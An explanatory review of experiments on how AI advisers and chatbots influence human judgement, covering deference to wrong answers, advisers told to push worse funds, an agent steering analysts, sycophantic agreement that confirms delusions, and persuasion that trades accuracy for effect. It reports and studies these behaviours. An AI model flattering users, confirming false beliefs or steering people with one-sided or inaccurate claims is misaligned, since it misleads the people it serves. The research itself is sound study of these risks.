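In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that people can check for themselves by reasoning, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. One question in the original test asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer that comes to mind is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in five minutes.

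Participants could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the correct answer to a puzzle or the tempting wrong one. In the first experiment, they consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. A third experiment added payment for correct answers and told people after each puzzle whether they were right.

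| Correct answers | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI system's answer with little scrutiny. That may be what happened, but they counted every case of following wrong advice as surrender, even if the person had thought about the puzzle. People without a chatbot also got more than half of their answers wrong. Someone who worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then saw the chatbot agree would still be counted as surrendering. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm from the advice.

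Pay and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20% to 42%. They also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points among paid participants and 12 points among unpaid ones. Chance could explain the difference between these drops, but there is no sign that wrong advice harmed paid participants less.

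In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. People with access still got slightly more of the puzzles right overall (about 51%) than people without it, because the chatbot was right about half the time.

### A choice between two index funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied advice that favours the adviser's side. Participants set aside a fixed amount in each of six periods and then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

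One fund is always better for a given payment, although the choice looks like a matter of taste. Someone who pays in 100 units keeps $(100-2)\times 0.91 = 89.2$ with A and $(100-6)\times 0.97 = 91.2$ with B, before any growth. The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so B is worth more whatever the market does. For payments of 66 units or less, A is better. Anyone who picks the other fund has chosen a dominated option, so this is an unusually clear test of decision quality.

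A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted. Some investors talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and others to another participant who earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted fund. In one version, investors were told that the chatbot belonged to their bank and warned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
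|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Bad advice from the neutral chatbot therefore misled 29 people in every 100, nearly half of those who would have chosen well. People who reported working as financial advisers were more persuasive than the other human advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot.

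The warning about the bank's bonus made no measurable difference. People learned from it that the adviser had an interest, but not which fund that interest favoured, so they couldn't correct for it by discounting that fund. They could only ignore the recommendation and do the calculations themselves, and few seem to have done that.

Financial knowledge gave people limited protection against misleading AI advice. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports that people who invested larger amounts tended to know more about finance, and that over 87% of them chose correctly without advice but fewer than half did with misleading AI advice. Among people who invested smaller amounts, only about 28% chose correctly without advice, and good advice from the neutral chatbot raised this to more than 74%.

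The experiment shows that one-sided advice can produce clear mistakes, but choosing the wrong fund cost participants less than 10 pence at any level of investment if the index grew at its expected rate. They were paid £4.46 on average. People would probably check more carefully before committing their pension, but real fund charges are harder to compare than the two in the experiment.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

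On 27 October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment with professional data analysts. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, fifty analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, to judge whether an advisory scheme for farms had worked and whether a fictional cooperative should expand it.

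Each analyst had to make four choices of method, such as whether to measure productivity as crop per hectare or crop per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Both options in each choice were reasonable, and a coin toss secretly decided which one the agent would argue for. The agent had instructions not to misrepresent the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

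The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An agent with no influence would have matched about half of their choices, so analysts were on average 72 percentage points more likely to choose a given option when the agent favoured it. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

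Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian report, says that agreement varied by choice, from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity.

The final recommendation moved much less. When the agent favoured expanding the scheme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the recommendation as a whole was statistically significant in a simple analysis ($p = 0.037$) but not in the main analysis ($p = 0.069$), which adjusted for differences between participants. By that stage the analysts had numerical results to compare with a target improvement of 3% to 4%, which left less room for persuasion. The agent could still have affected the recommendation indirectly, because those results depended on the earlier choices of method.

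This is very good evidence that the agent steered analysts, since a coin toss alone decided which side it took. It doesn't show that their decisions got worse, because the experiment had no wrong option, and an analyst with no strong view can reasonably adopt a method after hearing a sound argument for it. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without an agent made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. That doesn't prove that the agent helped, because those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average.

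It is more worrying that many of the analysts did not recognise how much the agent had influenced them. When explaining their choices, 77% reused the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, although Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. The estate agents who denied that a listing price had affected their valuations made a similar mistake.

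Even harmless steering of individuals could mislead the people who read their work. Suppose ten research teams each face an even choice between two methods. If they decide independently, the chance that at least nine pick the same one is about 2%. If they all use a model with the same leaning, and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance is about 58%. A reader would mistake the agreement for ten separate expert judgements. The figure for everyday work is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect.

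### Biases that come back stronger

An AI system can also pick up a bias by accident from the people whose judgements it learned from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The correct answer was "sad" half the time, but people said "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" about 65% of the time.

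A learning program can exaggerate a bias in people's labels because training rewards it for matching as many labels as possible. Suppose people have labelled 53 of every 100 pictures "sad", and the program can't tell which ones. Labelling a random 53% of the pictures "sad" would match about 50 of every 100 labels, while labelling them all "sad" would match 53. Training therefore pushes the program towards the more common label when it can't tell which one applies.

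Glickman and Sharot then showed the network's answers to new participants. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, far more often than people did when another person disagreed. Their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%, so a bias of 3 percentage points in the network's human training data had become a bias of about 6 in the new participants. The experiment passed the bias from people to the network and back only once, so it doesn't show that the bias would keep growing. In another of their tasks, people became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm, so the same process can also help.

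Writing assistants can also pass on a bias by suggesting words for people to use as their own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested either mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable sentences. Their posts leaned towards the view in the suggestions, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

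Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found similar shifts on topics such as the death penalty in experiments with more than 2,500 people, published in 2026. People tend to adopt views they have given reasons for, so an assistant that supplies the reasons may have more effect than a leaflet that states them. Neither team could say that anyone's opinion had become worse, because these topics have no agreed answer. But the assistants gave a one-sided set of arguments to people who were busy with something else, which makes selection neglect likely.

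### Advisers that agree too readily

An adviser that simply sides with the user removes a check on the user's own views, even though it introduces none from outside. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. At that ratio, if people endorsed 40% of a set of actions, the chatbots would endorse about 60%.

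Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. After talking to a flattering chatbot, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Some of them may have been right, however. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what later happened to their relationships.

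In experiments with more than 3,000 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of two parts of flattery, one-sided facts and warm validation. Flattering chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, mostly because they presented facts on only one side. Warm validation had more effect on how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the compliments would therefore leave much of the effect on opinions, just as removing appeals to fear and guilt would have in the Google DeepMind experiments.

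People's preferences give companies a reason to build agreeable advisers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained their preference among several AI advisers, and 31 said the one they preferred matched their own thinking, values or choices. Companies often train models on users' ratings, so if users rate agreement highly, training will tend to produce more of it.

### How often real conversations distort beliefs

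Experiments can't show how common any of this is in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read and grade the conversations.

They first looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality. A case was severe if the AI system confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. They then looked for signs that the user's picture had become distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief.

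| What the graders found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

AI systems distorted beliefs most often through flattering agreement, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was less common. In some of the worst cases, a user suspected that relatives or officials were persecuting them, and the AI system treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Users usually sought out this confirmation and built on it, so the beliefs often grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. Other users sent personal messages written by the AI system and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

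About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users were also more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential than to the average conversation, which fits the experiments on flattery.

These figures are the best available, but they could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actual distortion a likely minimum, because a user who acts on a false belief may never return to mention it. These events are so rare, however, that even a few false alarms could inflate the rate substantially. If the graders wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Some users also held the false belief before the conversation began, and a transcript can't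 show whether they would have dropped it if the AI system had disagreed.

The figures also don't measure how many people are affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one-in-five chance that at least one would show signs of distorted beliefs. But the cases are probably concentrated among a much smaller group, some of whom return to the same belief again and again. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and distortion was more common in those.

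The potential for distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had sent feedback on. Changes in the models or in who sends feedback could explain the rise. All the conversations come from one company's product, and newer models may behave differently.

### When it is sensible to rely on an adviser

One could reply to much of this evidence that people are right to rely on an adviser who is usually correct. Most patients do better by following their doctors, and most drivers by following their navigation systems. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and say that deference is harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values.

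The experiments allow a rough test. Let $a_0$ be the share of correct decisions that people make alone, $a_r$ the share when they have an adviser who is right, and $a_w$ the share when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is right with probability $q$, access to the adviser helps when

$$q\,a_r + (1-q)\,a_w > a_0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{a_0 - a_w}{a_r - a_w}$$

For Shaw and Nave's first experiment, this gives $(45.8-31.5)/(71.0-31.5)$, or 36%. The figure is low because people were often wrong on their own and sometimes rejected bad advice. The figure is 53% for their participants who received pay and feedback, and 55% for the fund choice with the neutral chatbot. A good current model would easily exceed all three figures on questions like these. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better without telling it to promote one, it was right 99% of the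 time.

The calculation depends on the adviser's accuracy on the specific question, which may be far below its overall accuracy. Step 3.5 Flash presumably answers most everyday questions well, but it was almost useless on turtles. Someone who already knows a subject needs a more accurate adviser than a beginner does. An investor who would choose correctly 87% of the time gains nothing by copying an adviser who is right 80% of the time.

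A good record also does not protect users if someone else decides when the adviser will be wrong. The model that could find the better fund 99% of the time cut correct choices by nearly half when instructed to promote the worse one. Accuracy on neutral questions measures only an adviser's ability, so customers also need to know what instructions its owner has given it. When a choice depends on the user's own priorities, there may be no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

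Even with an honest adviser, some answers are worth checking. Suppose a check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of errors, and a mistake would cost $L$. Checking pays when

$$(1-q)\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, and a check takes £2 worth of effort and catches 60% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about £67. By this rule, it was reasonable not to check a fund choice worth less than 10 pence, but it would be careless not to check a choice about a real pension.

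To apply the rule, people need some idea of how likely the adviser is to be wrong, and their own confidence is a poor guide. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right.

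## Whether fitting the message to the person makes it stronger

An adviser who knows something about the person asking can also choose the argument most likely to persuade them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this tailoring adds to AI persuasion, though many people expect it to make AI much more persuasive.

### Four kinds of fit

A company selling loans could fit its message to a person's demographics, writing about childcare costs to a 30-year-old parent and about roof repairs to a 65-year-old homeowner. This works if people in the same group have similar concerns. The company could also fit the message to personality, showing a noisy group holiday to an extravert and a quiet weekend to an introvert. The facts about the loan stay the same, but the message may feel more relevant.

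The company's chatbot can respond to what the person has just said, for example by discussing fees if they mention them. It doesn't need a profile, because the person supplies the information.

The company could also target a known weakness. If its records show that someone has missed a rent payment, it can offer cash within the hour, when that person is least able to shop around. Someone selling séances could look for people who have recently lost a relative. Demographic facts, personality and conversation can help a sender find information the person would want anyway. But targeting a weakness is more likely to cause process harm, because the sender picks a moment when the person will probably decide badly.

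### What a fitted message has to beat

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best for different people. In this invented example, two groups of equal size respond to two messages about a policy.

| Group | Message A, about cost | Message B, about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | Support rises 6 points | Support rises 3 points |
| 45 and over | Support rises 4 points | Support rises 5 points |

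Sending message A to everyone raises support by 5 points on average. Sending each group the message that works better on it raises support by 5.5 points, so tailoring adds half a point. An experimenter who compares matched messages with mismatched ones will find increases of 5.5 and 3.5 points, and report a gain of 2 points. Comparing matched messages with messages picked at random gives a gain of 1 point.

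In general, if $e_{im}$ is the effect of message $m$ on person $i$, the most that tailoring can add to the best single message is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_m e_{im} \;-\; \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e_{im}$$

where $N$ is the number of people. This is zero if the same message is best for everyone, even if some people respond to it much more than others do. The sender also has to know who belongs in which group. In the example, a sender who puts more than a quarter of people in the wrong group would do better to send everyone A.

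### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for personality targeting comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used a database of personality questionnaires to find which Facebook "Likes" were associated with which traits, such as *Stargate* with introversion. In the largest campaign, they advertised a British beauty shop to about 3.1 million women, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts.

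Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality had 54% higher odds of buying something than women who saw an ad for the opposite personality. About 15 in every 100,000 women who saw the matched ad bought something, compared with 10 in every 100,000 who saw the mismatched one. The matched ads reached nearly 1.6 million people, so the difference comes to roughly 84 sales.

Only the third campaign, for a puzzle game, compared a tailored ad with the company's usual one. The game's audience was mostly introverted, so the tailored ad was about winding down after a hard day, while the usual ad promised "intense action". The tailored ad led 37 people in every 10,000 to install the game, compared with 32 for the usual ad. It may simply have been a better ad for any audience, although a further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this doesn't explain the whole difference.

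Critics raised the more basic problem that Facebook didn't assign users to the ads at random. Its system looks for the people most likely to respond to each ad, and the same person could see more than one version. In the beauty campaign, the matched ads got no more clicks than the mismatched ones, but people who clicked on the matched ads bought more often. That could happen if Facebook had shown those ads to keener shoppers. The researchers replied that Facebook's system was unlikely to produce the same pattern in several differently designed studies. Both the extravert and introvert ads showed the pattern, which supports their reply, but settling the matter would take a randomised campaign.

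In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write the messages. Across several experiments with 1,788 people, they tested 33 effects of matching a message to someone's personality, moral concerns or politics. Twenty were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance alone. However, most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people, so they have the same limitation as the beauty campaign.

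Their last experiment compared personalised ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote an ad for each of 297 people based on their most distinctive trait. People who saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. Personalisation made no significant difference for a pair of sneakers. In both cases people only stated what they would pay and didn't have to pay it. The generic ads came from a one-line request to ChatGPT, and a marketing team that tested twenty generic ads might have found one that worked as well as the personalised ads.

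People's ratings of a message can also improve without any change in what they do. In another of these experiments, where each person saw only one version of a message, matching raised the message's ratings but not the amount people said they would spend or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites similar findings from chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

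Personality matching has had small effects in politics too. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in two experiments that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. They project that matching would sway about 2,490 of every 100,000 people, but they based this figure on ratings, not changed votes.

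### Demographic facts in debates and political messages

The most widely cited result on AI personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Nine hundred Americans each debated another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

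| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a human who had no facts |
|---|---|
| Human with the facts | 16% lower, not significant |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 22% higher, not significant |
| GPT-4 with the facts | 81% higher |

The 81% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 facts about the person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly attributes all of it to personalisation. Dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with the facts (1.812) by the ratio for GPT-4 without them (1.219) shows that the odds were about 49% higher when it had the facts. That difference was only just significant ($p = 0.04$), so it needs to be replicated.

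It isn't clear how GPT-4 used the facts, because its writing style hardly changed. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues. They also told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so picking the right argument may matter more than it would in a longer message that can include several.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested longer messages on 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on one of four political issues, either for a general reader or for someone with the participant's characteristics. The tailored messages used one to nine details, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Another group received messages tailored to deliberately wrong details.

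| Message | Average shift compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.2 points |
| Tailored to the person's real details | 4.8 points |
| Tailored to wrong details | 3.1 points |

The gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. The reported $p$-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points in favour of the generic message to just under 1 point in favour of the tailored one, so a large average benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more details made no clear difference. On sanctions against China, the generic message did significantly better, at 11.9 points compared with 7.3.

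One explanation is that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes that didn't fit the individuals. The researchers called the generic text the "best message", but they hadn't tested it against other generic texts, so a better one may exist. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that other models or methods might make personalisation work.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues used a tougher comparison. They showed more than 23,000 people video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and measured how different kinds of people responded to each ad. They then showed over 5,000 people either the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad, or one that a program chose using one to four of their personal characteristics. According to MIT News' *Study*, choosing by one characteristic, such as political party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best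 overall ad. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. A 70% gain can also be small in absolute terms, since it would raise a 2-point effect to 3.4 points.

### Responding to what the person has said

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalisation in chatbot conversations with British adults, as part of three experiments with 76,977 people. In the simplest version, the chatbot received the person's rating of a political statement and their written reasons for it before the conversation began. In other versions, the researchers trained the chatbot on similar information plus demographic details, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

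On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is the most precise estimate available. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The average effect is small compared with the overall shift of roughly 9 to 12 points that leading models produced.

However, the chatbots without this information could still respond to what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure only what background information adds to that. The same experiments give a rough idea of how much responding adds. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in conversation than with a fixed 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Some of this gain may come from length, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could cover more arguments. To separate the effect of responding from the effect of length, researchers could show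 some people the chatbot's side of somebody else's conversation, which would be just as long but would address that other person's doubts.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages on controversial American issues shifted views by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailored nor interactive versions were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

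### Why the results differ

The main experiments fitted different things and compared them with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Message fitted to | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty ads, 2017 | Extraversion or introversion | Ads for the opposite personality | 54% higher odds of buying |
| Puzzle game ads, 2017 | Introversion | The company's usual ad | 15% higher odds of installing |
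| Rome ads, 2024 | Most distinctive trait | Untested generic ads | Would pay $117 more |
| Sneaker ads, 2024 | Most distinctive trait | Untested generic ads | Not significant |
| Debates, 2025 | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | About 49% higher odds of agreeing more |
| Written political messages, 2024 | One to nine personal details | An untested generic message | 1.4 points weaker, not significant |
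| Political videos, 2023 | One characteristic | The best of the tested ads | Up to 70% more effective |
| Political conversations, 2025 | Views, reasons and demographics | The same chatbots without this information | 0.43 points stronger |

The comparison explains part of the disagreement, because a mismatched ad is easier to outperform than a good generic one. It can't explain all of it, since the political videos had the toughest comparison and tailoring still worked better. The program that chose the videos used data on how thousands of people had responded to them, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to, say, a religious man of 60. Data on which messages work on whom seems to matter more than a long list of facts about someone.

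How much tailoring helps probably also depends on the subject. People want different things from a weekend in Rome, so an ad can offer one person nightlife and another museums. In politics, an argument that persuades one group often persuades the others. Across 59 experiments, Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) found that American political ads had similarly small effects on different kinds of voters. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) argues that broad appeals can increase support for climate action without individual targeting.

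Few studies have tested tailoring directly with newer models, and the available evidence doesn't suggest a sudden jump in its effect. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI-written ads matched human-written ones when both were tailored to personality, but beat them when both used general appeals such as authority. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did across levels of personalisation, which suggests that the models' advantage didn't depend on personalisation. In the sponsored-book experiment, which also used recent models, tailoring the pitch was a weaker predictor of success than adding caveats about the other books.

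### Changing beliefs about conspiracies

Fitting evidence to a person can also improve their judgement. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

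The method works because people believe the same theory for different reasons. Someone might think explosives destroyed the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. An article about the hijackers wouldn't address this, but a chatbot can reply that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. This is rational persuasion because the person can check the claim and argue back. The method usually moved beliefs closer to the truth.

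The conversations seem to persuade people mainly through facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the conversations and found that the effect weakened substantially only when the model was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. It is less clear how much the effect depends on fitting the facts to the person. Earlier corrections, mostly written for a general audience, tended to have modest effects, especially on committed believers. But the original experiments did not test tailoring separately, because they compared the conversations with chats about unrelated subjects rather than with an equally long set of general facts.

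The benefit also seems fairly specific, in that people mostly corrected one belief and did not clearly become better at judging the next theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the conversations worked even on theories about recent events, such as the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, when little corrective evidence existed. But they didn't make people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. Belief in other popular theories fell by a barely significant 3.3 points, or a non-significant 2.3 after adjusting for who returned to the follow-up.

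The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. Afterwards, people who had heard false claims had a second conversation that corrected those claims.

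The result shows that fitting a conversation to someone's doubts doesn't by itself favour the truth. It doesn't show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic, because these people started out undecided. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote conspiracy theories. That restriction protects people only if whoever runs the chatbot chooses to impose it, and the model could still mislead by presenting only some of the true facts.

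### Weaknesses, private data and long acquaintance

None of these experiments tested messages that deliberately target a person's weakness, which is the most worrying kind of fit. The paper on the Facebook campaigns warned that a casino could aim its ads at people with traits linked to problem gambling, but the campaigns tested only ads for ordinary products.

Fraud provides some evidence that sellers can find vulnerable people. In 2021, the American marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge after its employees sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudsters who preyed on the elderly. The employees helped the fraudsters find people likely to respond to deceptive letters, such as false prize notices. The fraudsters could send everyone the same letter, because the tailoring was in choosing who received it. An experiment that only compares two wordings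 would not detect this danger.

A small average effect can't rule out serious harm to a few people. If personalisation moved 1% of people by 43 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.43 points, the same as in the British conversations. Nothing suggests that this happened there.

Researchers can't ethically try to push bereaved people into debt, but they could test whether removing harmful messages helps. A platform could randomly block gambling ads for some users and compare their later gambling losses with those of users who still saw the ads. If blocking the ads helped people with signs of a gambling problem far more than it helped others, that would be good evidence that the ads exploit a weakness.

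Most experiments also left private information untested. They used facts that a campaign could buy or a short survey could collect, while a personal chatbot may know about an illness, an affair or a family quarrel. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg doubts that more intimate data would add much. The finding that extra demographic details brought no benefit fits this view, but a single secret may be more useful to a manipulator than nine such details.

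Short experiments also don't show what a chatbot could do after months of learning about someone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation, and most of its studies tested a single occasion, often just one message. The texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues lasted a week, but it didn't compare AI agents with and without memory of personal details. Researchers could make that comparison by giving two groups the same assistant for six months, with its memory switched off for one group. The assistant would then recommend the same harmless but slightly worse product to everyone.

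## How these effects compare with ordinary persuasion

Personal details add little to a chatbot's influence, but the conversations themselves moved people by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Whether that is a lot depends on what leaflets, canvassers and advertisements achieve without AI. Political campaigns offer some of the best evidence, because researchers have tested them in many large experiments.

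### Campaigns and advertisements

In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. They found effects in only two rare situations. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters it might persuade. The other was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but this effect faded.

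Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested ads weekly during the 2016 presidential campaign on a total of 34,000 people, showing some a political ad and others a car insurance ad. The political ads moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale. They moved intended votes by about 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, similarly put the realistic effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point.

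Ordinary persuasion can have a sizeable effect on the people it reaches and still barely change an election result. These findings can therefore be consistent with the persuasion rates in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, several of which are above 10%. One comes from a study of Fox News by DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007). In towns where cable companies had started to carry the channel, the Republican vote share rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The persuasion rate is much higher, about 12%, because it excludes the many people who did not watch the channel and the viewers who would have voted Republican anyway. It also reflects months or years of viewing rather than a single advertisement.

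### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested personalisation on British adults, also compared 19 language models and several ways of making them more persuasive. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

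Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more than a model's size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same approach on reward schedules rather than arguments. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

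The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions on how to argue. Telling them to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: appealing to the other person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and swaps personal experiences.

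Each extra factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, but the more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The next table compares the average of all the versions tested with the researchers' estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

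| | Average version | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average version and between six and seven in the most persuasive one. If each claim added 0.3 points, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. This is only a rough estimate, because the 0.3 is a correlation and may not be the effect of adding a claim.

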